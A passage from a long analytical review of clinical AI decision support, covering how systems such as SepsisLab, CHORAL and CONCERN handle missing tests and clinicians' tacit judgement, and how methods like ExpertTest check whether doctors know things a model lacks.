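A second model turns the measured and estimated values into a risk. The program calculates how much a missing test matters by multiplying the standard deviation of the estimate by the amount the risk changes when that value changes by one unit. Suppose the lactate estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 mmol/L and each unit changes the risk by 8 percentage points. Lactate then contributes 12 points of uncertainty to the risk. If sodium has a standard deviation of 4 mmol/L but each unit changes the risk by only half a point, it contributes 2. Lactate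 goes to the top of the list, even though the sodium estimate has the larger standard deviation. The full formula squares these contributions, adds them up and includes extra terms for tests that tend to rise and fall together.

This shortcut assumes that the risk changes roughly in a straight line near the estimate, and the team trained the model to make that approximately true. SepsisLab adds a fast way to choose the next test using the uncertainty that missing values cause in a neural network. The team describes its paper as the first to study model uncertainty caused by missing values, but that claim is too broad given the earlier work at Duke.

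The version that Zhang and colleagues showed to clinicians used a slower method. It drew many sets of plausible values for the missing tests, ran the model on each set and measured how much the resulting risks varied. For each test, it then tried 500 possible results and calculated how much they would reduce this variation on average. The screen listed the five tests expected to reduce it most.

That version decided when to recommend tests by a different measure, the entropy of the risk *p*:

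*e* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The program recommended more tests when *e* was above 0.25. With natural logarithms, this covers every risk between about 7% and 93%. The rule's weakness is that entropy depends only on the risk. A patient with a risk of 50% has the highest possible entropy, even if the record has a result for every test on the list.

Clinicians could also preview the effect of a test before ordering it. The screen plotted the patient's risk over time, with a grey band for the uncertainty. When a clinician clicked on lactate, a red line and band showed how the forecast might look with a lactate result, and clicking on a second test showed the combined effect. The band is more trustworthy than the line. A consistent model's predicted risk, averaged over all the results a test might give, equals its current prediction, so the line can move only if the program assumes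 a particular result. One clinician described a score going from 5 to 15 in the preview, which a busy reader could easily mistake for an actual forecast.

### What the clinicians thought of it

Zhang and colleagues tested the prototype with the six clinicians whose complaints had shaped it, five doctors and a nurse from one hospital. In sessions of about 30 minutes, each reviewed ten past cases, half of them sepsis, and commented aloud. All six liked the recommendations and said they would use them. They saw the program as less of a rival than the existing alert, because it helped them gather evidence and left the diagnosis to them. Some doubted whether the predictions would be reliable, and one warned against showing too much at once.

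This is useful feedback on a design but weak evidence that the design works. The prototype was not connected to the hospital's records, and nobody measured whether the clinicians ordered better tests or diagnosed sepsis sooner. One enthusiastic doctor said that if the model needed certain labs, "I will order those labs." His response hints at a risk of automation bias, in which doctors order whatever the program lists and patients have extra blood tests as a result.

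### Checking the 11% figure

RT reported that adding "8% of the recommended data" improved SepsisLab's accuracy by 11%. In that experiment, the program started with only patients' vital signs and could then request from 2% to 8% of the additional values. Yin and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

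| Data | 2% extra, chosen by SepsisLab | 8% extra, chosen by SepsisLab | 8% extra, chosen at random | All recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (US intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.793 | 0.849 |
| Ohio State | 0.823 | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.934 |

The press figure matches only the Ohio State result, where AUROC rose by 0.106, or about 11 points, between 2% and 8%. On the two public datasets, it rose by 4 to 5 points. The 8% is the share of extra values the program could request, not a share of what it recommended.

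The better result is in the last column, where the model did almost as well with a well-chosen 8% of the extra values as with everything on record. The same number of random values helped much less. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their own test on MIMIC-III, where AUROC was 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.89 with 9.6% of them and 0.90 with all of them.

Both experiments used old records, so when SepsisLab requested a test that nobody had done at that hour, there was no result to reveal. Yin and colleagues instead estimated the result from the patient's other values and treated the estimate as a measurement. They do not say how often this happened, but it may have been common, since lactate was missing about nine times in ten. Only a study in which clinicians run the recommended tests would show how much those tests help.

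In August 2024, Yin and colleagues said SepsisLab was still being introduced at Ohio State's medical centre and evaluated by clinicians there. RT reported that the US National Institutes of Health had given Ping Zhang, who led the work, further funding to continue it.

### Searching first and leaving the rest as questions

SepsisLab can fill in missing data only with a test. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first checks whether the record could supply what is missing. It is designed for psychiatrists who see a patient every few weeks and want to know how the patient has been in between. It uses short weekly questionnaires and data from the patient's phone on movement, sleep and phone use. Four copies of a language model each predict how one problem (depression, anxiety, stress or poor sleep) will develop over the next two weeks.

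After its first prediction, each copy lists the information it would need to be more certain. Suppose a student has almost stopped leaving home. The student's record contains whether this has happened before and whether low mood followed. Koh and colleagues call the need for this kind of information an internal gap. The reason the student is staying home is an external gap, because no phone sensor records it.

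For an internal gap, the record is searched by ordinary software rather than a language model, so the search cannot invent data. It retrieves the current values, up to five earlier periods, the date when the change began and what followed similar past changes, or returns "unavailable" if it finds nothing. The language model then revises its prediction once. For an external gap, the psychiatrist sees a question on screen to ask the patient at the next visit.

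The team tested the system on past data from 74 American college students. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad periods and the share of good periods that it predicted correctly. Balanced accuracy was 0.673 with the search and 0.640 without it. The search also made the system predict deterioration less often. False alarms among students who were doing well fell from 19.1% to 14.4%, but the share of real deteriorations it predicted also fell, from 44% to 40%. Assuming that nothing would change gave a balanced accuracy of 0.672, although that method cannot predict any deterioration.

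The system is designed to search for missing information only when the language model's first prediction differs from the patient's current state. If the model predicts that a student who is well will stay well, the system does not search, and some of the deteriorations it misses will be cases of this kind.

The questions for the psychiatrist were less successful. Koh and colleagues asked 22 psychiatry clinicians to compare reports from CHORAL with those from a simpler version that used a single copy of the model. On a seven-point scale for how well the reports helped them identify what still needed checking, the clinicians rated CHORAL 4.84 and the simpler version 4.57, but the difference was not statistically significant. One clinician called the suggested questions "fairly generic", and others said they would have to reword them for each patient.

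These questions are not queries as defined here, because the patient's answer never reaches CHORAL. If the student explains that she has been at home with a broken ankle, the psychiatrist can disregard the warning about depression, but CHORAL's prediction stays the same.

The line between the two kinds of gap also depends on what the system can access. The clinicians said that deciding what to follow up required knowing the patient's main complaint, medication, treatment history and recent life events. A clinic's records would normally hold the first three, but CHORAL had only the phone data and questionnaires, so it could only leave them as questions. With access to those records, it could look up a change of medication and ask only about life events.

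## Clinical judgement that has not been put into rules

The nurse who thinks the bleeding man looks worse than his numbers has information that is not in the record, and she may be unable to write it down. People call this judgement, but they also use the word for several other things, and a system would have to obtain each of them differently.

### What makes knowledge tacit

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face they know among thousands, for example, but usually can't say how. How much they can tell depends partly on how they are asked. Polanyi notes that when police show a witness a collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features, the witness can convey much of what they remember. The witness still has to match the remembered nose to a pictured one, and can't explain how they do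 that either.

Unformalised knowledge, such as the fact that blood thinners worsen bleeding, is knowledge an expert could state in full. A rough test for it is to have an expert write down what they know and give it to a beginner. If the beginner then decides as well as the expert, the knowledge only needed writing down. If the beginner still gets cases wrong that the expert gets right, the expert was using something they had not written down.

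Vague terms in guidelines, such as "severe" or "recent", cause a different problem. Two experts may list exactly the same signs of severe disease and still set different thresholds for it. No correct threshold exists until somebody chooses one, so interviewing the experts for longer would not reveal it.

Value judgements concern what matters to the patient, such as whether a longer life is worth a harsh treatment. The patient may be able to explain this clearly, but even the most experienced doctor cannot supply it for them.

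Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, divide the diagnosis of melanoma (a skin cancer) into a prediction, which AI can make, and a judgement, which they leave to the doctor. They group intuition, feelings and value judgements together among the human parts of a decision. This grouping is too coarse for a system that asks questions, because the system would have to ask the doctor about a suspicious mole and the patient how much scarring they would accept.

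### Three hard cases

Nurses can put into words some of what makes them think a patient looks ill. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what they notice: a paler patient who needs slightly more oxygen each time, blood pressure that recovers more slowly after the nurse turns the patient over, or a small change in alertness. A system could ask about each of these. How nurses combine these signs, and how they recognise a change too slight to describe, is tacit knowledge, so for that a system can only ask for their overall impression.

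"Clinically stable" is mainly a vague term. A hospital could define it as a pulse under 100, a systolic pressure of at least 100 and no fever for 24 hours, and software could then apply that definition to everyone. But a doctor might still call a man stable if his pulse is 104 and always has been. The hospital could easily add part of her reasoning to the definition by comparing the pulse with the patient's usual one. After several such additions, she may still have reasons she can't express. Until the hospital defines the term, each doctor will use their own understanding of it to answer a program that asks "Is he stable?"

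The last case is a patient who would refuse the recommended treatment. Suppose a program recommends removing a woman's larynx because surgery gives her the best chance of surviving her cancer, but she would rather accept a higher risk of dying than lose her natural voice. The program's prediction about survival may be correct, but its recommendation assumes that she values survival more than her voice. Her preference isn't tacit if she can state it, although some patients work out what they want only by talking it through.

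In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) discuss a similar conflict, in which someone risks harm by refusing medicine from a care robot. Even with more medical knowledge, the robot would not know how to weigh the refusal against the possible harm.

### Asking only for the conclusion

A formal system can use a doctor's tacit knowledge by asking only for the doctor's conclusion, not the reasons for it. The Wells score does this for pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. Imam Abdulrahman Bin Faisal University's *Wells probability score for PE* lists its seven items. Signs of a clot in a leg vein add 3 points. A heart rate above 100, recent surgery or immobility, and a previous clot add 1.5 each, while coughing up blood and cancer add 1 each. The remaining item adds 3 points if the doctor thinks an embolism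 is more likely than any other diagnosis.

That opinion is worth 3 of the maximum 12.5 points, and it can decide the result. A woman with chest pain and a pulse of 110, but none of the other findings, scores 1.5 if her doctor thinks a pulled muscle is more likely than an embolism. About 15% of patients in that score group have an embolism. If the doctor thinks an embolism is more likely, she scores 4.5 and moves to a group where 29% have one. In a simpler version of the score, any total above 4 makes an embolism "likely", and she would normally go straight to a CT scan instead of having a blood test first.

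Doctors agree only moderately on this item. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a kappa of 0.50 for the opinion item, and 0.38 and 0.47 for the score as a whole. If two doctors assessed the same patients and each answered yes for half of them, a kappa of 0.50 would mean they gave the same answer for 75%.

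In *Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer*, two reviewers scored about 900 past patients at a public hospital in New York. For 24% of the patients, one reviewer's Wells score rated an embolism likely and the other's rated it unlikely. The reviewers always agreed on the revised Geneva score, which uses only objective findings, but it put 72% of patients in its intermediate group, where a score is least helpful. Despite the disagreements, the Wells ratings were still informative, as an embolism was present in 29% of the patients both reviewers rated likely to have one, 16% of those they disagreed about and 10% of those both rated unlikely to have one.

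*Age-Adjusted D-Dimer in the Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism* replaced the doctor's opinion with fixed criteria for ruling out other diagnoses, but the score did not predict embolisms significantly better. *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* describes a program that calculated the score from hospital records, without a doctor's input. The reviewers who checked its results gave every patient the 3 points for the doctor's opinion. That may have been a fair guess, since a doctor had ordered a scan for these patients, but an item with the same value for everyone cannot help to tell them apart. It also means that nobody can score below 3, so the lowest-risk group is always empty.

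The wording of the item also matters. *Discrepancy Between Clinician Gestalt and Subjective Component of the Wells Score* (Akhter, Kline and colleagues, 2018) reports a mismatch between doctors' overall impression of the risk and their answer to this item. A mismatch can arise when the two questions have different correct answers. If a doctor puts the chance of an embolism at 30% and the chance of each of five other diagnoses at 14%, an embolism is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient probably doesn't have one. The score can also count evidence twice, because a fast pulse may lead a doctor to think an embolism more likely, and the score then adds points for both the pulse and the doctor's judgement.

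Some hospitals ask staff directly how worried they are about a patient. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* describes two such tools at a children's hospital. One is a flag that staff set when they think a child is at high risk of getting worse. The other is a rating of the care team's concern from 0 (none) to 3 (significant). The study covered two years but could assess the rating only in the last six months, because too few staff used it before July 2024.

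### Inferring worry from what nurses do

A worried nurse checks on a patient more often, and in most hospitals each check leaves a timestamp. When charts were on paper, she could also circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. Electronic records have no equally visible signal, and colleagues rarely read the comments that nurses type into them.

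CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is an early warning system that infers nurses' worry from these traces. Its model uses how often and when nurses record observations, along with related behaviour such as their decisions about giving medication. A blood pressure reading at 3 a.m. can raise the score even if the pressure is normal, because a nurse chose to take it. Rossetti and colleagues trained the model on 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The system updates the score every hour and shows doctors and nurses a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name.

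Between 2020 and 2022, the team tested it for a year in each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the icon and 37 to continue as usual. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and left out patients with do-not-resuscitate orders or receiving palliative care.

| Outcome | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
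| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 8.6% shorter |

NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Rossetti and colleagues say the stay was 11.2% shorter, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and their unadjusted averages both give 8.6%. They think the extra transfers to intensive care helped because patients arrived while treatment could still change the outcome.

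The transfers also complicate the result for deaths. The analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event, so it left out the death of someone who moved to intensive care and died there a week later. A system that sends more people to intensive care will therefore seem to prevent some deaths that still happen but are not counted. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole difference in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 133 more deaths and 58 fewer transfers than they did. Even if all 58 extra patients had died after their transfer, they would account for less than half of the 133.

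The trial compared a whole package, including the icon and the attention it drew, with usual care, so it did not test whether nurses' behaviour or vital signs predict deterioration better. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as predictors of death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead, using the records of 63,285 intensive care patients from 208 American hospitals. When a standard score based on vital signs flagged a patient, it was right 12% of the time. A model that used only how often staff recorded observations was right 19% of the time, and a model that used both kinds of data was right 26% of the time. All three caught roughly a quarter of the patients who deteriorated. Some of the combined model's improvement over the standard score may come from fitting the model to these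 data, since the standard score was a fixed rule.

Messages between staff are another possible source. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, trained a model on 1.5 million pager messages at a hospital in Tennessee. Its AUROC for predicting deterioration within 12 hours was 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the hospital's existing score and 0.80 for the two combined. Arvelo and colleagues suggest that a single field for worry may lose details that a message keeps. However, in 28% of cases nobody had sent a message in the 12 hours before the patient deteriorated.

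None of these systems sends a query, so they take up no extra time. But a nurse's behaviour is ambiguous. She may check a patient often because she is worried, because a relative keeps calling her over, or because the ward is quiet. If a hospital changed its rules on how often to take observations, the pattern of checks would also change in meaning, just as routine lactate testing would mislead a model trained on doctors' orders. A red icon may also prompt more checks, which could keep the score high.

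### Writing a rule with exceptions

The most formal approach is to write the judgement down as a rule and add exceptions until nobody can think of another. Townsend and colleagues do this for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms, using the example of a robot that helps someone dress at home. They begin with a simple rule that respects the user's autonomy by having the robot open the curtains when the user tells it to.

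They then look for cases where following the rule would cause harm. Opening the curtains while the user is undressed would expose them to the street, so they add an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But refusing could badly upset the user, so in the final version the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is "highly distressed". In practice, ethicists, lawyers, carers and users would settle such trade-offs together.

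Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the result into logic. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be a duty to open the curtains, *n* a duty to keep them closed and *s* a duty to explain. Then the rule is

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

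where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Once *a*, *d* and *h* each have the value true or false, a computer can work out what the robot should do, and it will always reach the same answer.

Giving *h* a value is difficult. The robot has cameras, a microphone and readings from the user's smartwatch, and software could turn these into a distress level of, say, 0.6 out of 1. Somebody then has to decide whether 0.6 counts as "highly distressed". Lowering the threshold leaves fewer people upset but exposes more people at the window, so the choice involves values as well as measurement. Townsend and colleagues accept that applying a principle "always involves judgement", and that rule writers can't be sure they have found every exception.

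The robot might avoid much of this by telling the user that they are undressed and asking whether to open the curtains anyway. Under the rule as written, a user who doesn't mind being seen has to become highly distressed before the robot will do as they ask.

Newer work does build the user's answer into a rule. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a home robot that finds someone lying on the floor. It must call emergency support within four minutes unless the person does not assent. Using checking software, they found that this exception could also block the call the robot must make if a smoke alarm goes off soon afterwards. Taken literally, the exception also applies to an unconscious person, who does not assent either. If the robot records silence as "false", it will not call for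 the person who most needs help. The rule therefore needs separate values for "no" and "no answer".

### Broken legs

Rule writers miss exceptions that are too rare to appear in their data. In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gives the example of a sociologist whose equation predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight from facts such as his age and how introverted he is. The equation gives a probability of 90%, but then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would now ignore the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data behind it.

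The blood thinner is a less extreme case. Many patients take one, so researchers could collect enough examples to add blood thinner use to the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Ordinary data collection could not cover every rare event that might matter, but a person who sees one can recognise its importance at once.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, warns that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula whenever they like find too many exceptions. Suppose a formula is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor overrules it for 20 of the 100. If the formula was wrong about 8 of those 20 and right about the other 12, the doctor has corrected 8 errors and made 12 new ones. The number of correct judgements falls to 76, though the doctor may well remember mainly the 8 corrections.

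A broken leg is a good reason to overrule the equation because anyone can check that the leg is broken and nearly everyone agrees on what follows. A clinician's feeling that a patient is somehow different has neither advantage. The feeling may still be right, and researchers can test statistically whether such feelings improve a model's predictions.

### Can judgement ever be formalised?

Some people hold that clinical judgement can never be fully formalised. One regress argument is that every rule contains terms someone has to apply, such as "highly distressed", and any further rule for applying them contains terms of its own, so at some point a person has to judge that the case fits without another rule.

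Clinicians often want to make the final judgement themselves. Göndöcs and Dörfler interviewed 17 dermatologists, 11 of them from the private clinic where Göndöcs is operational director, and concluded that AI should support doctors' decisions without replacing them. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, heard similar views from 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and others. Although interviews like these are good evidence of what clinicians will accept, they cannot establish what software can learn.

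The regress argument works against rules that people write by hand, but a model trained on examples doesn't need anyone to state the rule. Engineers trained software to recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, by using labelled photographs, although nobody had written down how people do it. Doctors who cannot say exactly what makes a mole suspicious can likewise label thousands of pictures, and Göndöcs and Dörfler acknowledge that such training has succeeded in classifying skin cancer. So the fact that experts can't explain a skill is weak evidence that a machine can't acquire it.

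Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, extends this idea to the faint signs that alert experts to trouble early. She proposes that systems record these signs over long periods and that experts check the interpretations, so that the signs become partly computable without fixed rules. No experiment has tested this proposal yet.

CONCERN's model depends on nurses continuing to use their intuition, so it does not show that this intuition is already computable. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a hospital replaced nurses' rounds with automatic monitors that took readings on a fixed schedule, the pattern the model relies on would disappear. The skin cancer software, by contrast, needs only the picture once it has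 been trained.

Whether a model can take over a judgement therefore depends on its data. It needs the cues that clinicians use, and a triage program without a camera misses the visual ones. It also needs records of what happened to earlier patients, or at least of what experts thought of them. There must be enough similar cases, and a true broken-leg case has almost none. A language model that has read widely may know what a broken leg implies even if no patient in its data had one, but someone still has to tell it that the current patient does.

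More data helps less with the patient's own values. If records showed that 80% of women with the same cancer accepted surgery, a model might predict that the next patient would too. It would be wrong about a woman who would refuse surgery to keep her voice, though she could easily have said so if asked.

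## Testing whether clinicians know something the model does not

A patient who would refuse surgery clearly has information that a survival model lacks. It is less clear that clinicians do, because a doctor may know only what is already in the system's inputs, and asking would then waste the doctor's time. Hospitals can investigate this before they build any query, since their records show what doctors decided and what happened to the patients afterwards.

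### Less accurate but better informed

It is tempting to check whether the doctors were more accurate than the model. But someone can hold a useful fact and still predict badly because they make poor use of everything else. Alur and colleagues show this with an artificial example, in which the outcome is

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

The algorithm and the expert both have access to *X*, but only the expert has access to *U*. *X* can be anything between −2 and 2, *U* can be anything between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The algorithm's best prediction is *X*, which differs from the outcome by *U* plus the noise. Its mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome) is therefore 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33.

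The expert uses both facts crudely, counting +1 for each positive fact and −1 for each negative one. The expert is also inconsistent, which adds random error. The expert's mean squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's, and is still 1.92 after the best possible rescaling of the predictions.

The expert could still improve the algorithm by telling it only whether *U* is positive. The algorithm would add half a point if *U* is positive and subtract half a point otherwise, which would reduce its error from 1.33 to 1.08. A hospital that stopped consulting the expert because 2.67 is higher than 1.33 would lose that improvement.

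### Swapping the decisions of matching patients

In the same 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues introduce ExpertTest, a method for detecting such information in real records. It starts from the null hypothesis

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

where *Ŷ* is the human's decision, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given". Under this hypothesis, once you know a patient's inputs, learning what the doctor decided does not help you predict what happened to the patient.

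To test whether doctors use information the model lacks, an analyst pairs patients whose model inputs are identical or as close as possible. For each pair, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions, leaving their outcomes unchanged. The analyst then counts the errors across the whole dataset. After repeating this 1,000 times, the analyst checks how often the shuffled decisions produced as few errors as the real ones. If they almost never did, the doctors were probably using information the model did not have.

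Suppose Ana and Beth both arrive with bleeding and have the same nine values on the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The doctor admits Ana, who turns out to need an urgent procedure, and sends Beth home, where she recovers. Both decisions were right. Swapping the decisions would send Ana home and admit Beth, creating two errors. If the doctor had sent Ana home and admitted Beth, the swap would have removed two errors. If the doctor had admitted both women, or if both had needed the procedure, the swap would not have changed the number of errors.

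The test therefore depends only on pairs with different decisions and different outcomes. If doctors knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, they would admit the wrong patient in about half of these pairs. The result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to admit a healthy one, because swapping the decisions in one of these pairs adds or removes one error of each kind.

### The bleeding study

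Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. They then compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit every patient whose score is above a threshold.

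| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than all three rules, and only slightly more accurate than admitting everyone who scored above 0 (53%). But when the team swapped the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 42 swaps raised the error and only 2 lowered it. If the doctors had only the nine inputs to go on, a result this favourable to them would be as unlikely as getting at most two tails in 44 coin tosses, which is about 1 in 18 billion. With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, which could easily be luck.

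The other 956 swaps made no difference, partly because doctors admitted most patients anyway. The test is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but it does not show that this information often changed what they did.

The test also doesn't identify what information the doctors might have had that the score lacked. Some of it could have come from the exact laboratory results, because doctors see the numbers while the score sorts them into bands. When the team matched patients on the exact values instead, 36 swaps raised the error and 6 lowered it, so the banding cannot be the whole explanation. Age may be another source, since the score leaves it out. A doctor who admitted an 85-year-old and sent home a 25-year-old with the same nine values would appear to have private information, although the hospital could get both ages from the record without asking anyone.

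### Why a threshold of 7 is not the better rule

Out of 1,000 patients like those in the study, about 420 would have an adverse outcome. Admitting only patients with scores above 7 would miss roughly 113 of them, while the doctors would miss about 4. But the doctors would admit 441 people unnecessarily, compared with about 93 using the threshold.

Accuracy counts missing a patient who needs care and admitting someone unnecessarily as equally bad. On these figures, the doctors' decisions are better if a miss is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, and few people would set that ratio lower when the missed patient may bleed to death at home. Under American and international guidelines, a rule for sending patients home should catch at least 99% of those who need care, but a threshold of 7 catches 73%. The team also chose this threshold by looking for the most accurate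 one in the same data.

A threshold of 1, which the guidelines accept, is a fairer comparison. For every 1,000 patients, it would avoid about 52 unnecessary admissions compared with the doctors' decisions, but miss about 4 more people who needed care. The score therefore rivals the doctors' judgement, even though they know things it leaves out.

### Patients who look the same to every model

A hospital that wants to use doctors' extra information also needs to know which patients it helps with. Matching patients on identical inputs splits them into groups too small to show this. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same patients, found 669 different combinations of the nine inputs among 2,893 people, most of them shared by only a handful.

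The follow-up uses larger groups, whose members may have different inputs but look the same to every model in some chosen class. Let *F* be that class. A group of patients *S* is algorithmically indistinguishable, within a tolerance *α*, if

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ *α* for every model *f* in *F*

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that no model in the class can do much to separate the patients in the group who will have an adverse outcome from those who won't. If the doctors' decisions still separate them, the doctors are contributing something that no model in the class can.

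In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, every model puts each patient's risk of an adverse outcome at 50%, and 50 of them do have one. Doctors admit 60 of the 100, including 40 of the 50 who have an adverse outcome. The risk is then 40 out of 60, or 67%, for patients the doctors chose to admit, and 10 out of 40, or 25%, for the rest. A system could use the doctor's opinion to replace its 50% with one of these figures, which would reduce the mean squared error from 0.25 to about 0.21. In another group, where doctors' decisions had no connection with the outcomes, the risk would stay at 50% whatever the doctor thought, and the system could skip asking the doctor.

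For the bleeding patients, the class of models consisted of every decision tree that predicts from at most three yes-or-no splits on the nine inputs and the total score. This class produced only seven groups of patients, ordered by risk. Among the 724 patients set aside for testing, doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes within these groups, most clearly in the fourth. In the highest-risk group, doctors admitted everyone, so their decisions could not distinguish between patients.

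Across all patients, however, using the doctors' decisions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a statistically insignificant change.

Alur and colleagues also considered policies that, for each group, admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decisions to the doctors. One policy left only the fourth group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It caught 97.4% of patients with an adverse outcome, which is below the 99% norm. It needlessly admitted 53.6% of the other patients, while the doctors needlessly admitted 77.0%. The team picked out this policy after evaluating all 2,187 possibilities on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

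### When experts see the same picture

Clinicians can also add something the model lacks by reading the same data differently. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied the idea to 500 chest X-rays and eight models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five radiologists served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists, who saw only the X-rays, did about as well overall as the models.

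For 148 patients (29.6%), all eight models predicted a collapsed lung. The reported rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly ruled it out in 18 of the 42 but missed it in 17 of the 106, making 41 errors against the models' 42. Another made more errors than the models. The paper counts all three radiologists as better in this group because it uses a correlation measure on which any model that gives every patient the same answer scores zero. The radiologists' opinions were informative on this measure, but replacing the models with a radiologist would hardly have reduced the number of errors.

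These models also date from 2021 or earlier. Since the radiologists had only the images, a better image model might learn to detect whatever they were seeing. A better model would not help if a patient takes a blood thinner that was never recorded.

### Adding a clinician's estimate to a model

Researchers have also asked clinicians for a numerical estimate and added it to the calculation, which is closer to a query than reusing old decisions. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) used diagnosis, age, 11 physiological measurements and a few other items to predict whether seriously ill patients at five American hospitals would survive for 180 days. The researchers interviewed the doctors on the third day and compared their predictions with the model's for 4,028 patients. The model had an AUROC of 0.78, and the doctors ranked patients equally well. Combining the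 two sets of predictions raised the AUROC to 0.82. Some of the gain may have come from doctors using the same data better than a fairly simple formula could.

An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling what people see. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They did so with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from an AI model that used only the image. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

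Having the history brought the radiologists' probability estimates 4.0% closer to the reference diagnosis, a small gain of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because the five specialists who supplied the reference diagnosis had also seen the history.

The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, even though they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. The predictions were useful when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and harmful when it was uncertain.

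A formula did better at combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided estimate. When Agarwal and colleagues put both into a standard statistical model, the AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. This favours systems that collect the person's information and combine it with their own prediction. The team warns that people might change their answers if they knew a machine would combine them with its own, which the experiment did not test.

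*CheXthought* (2026), a much larger but less controlled dataset, also suggests that context helps only sometimes. It contains written reasoning from radiologists and trainees, including 84,515 readings of X-rays whose reports contained clinical context. Readings that mentioned the context were accurate 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for those that did not. The benefit was largest for conditions that the referral often names or implies, such as an enlarged heart in someone with known heart failure, but for some conditions the readings that mentioned context were less accurate. Readers chose whether to mention the context, so the cases where they did may have differed in other ways.

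### Tests on richer models

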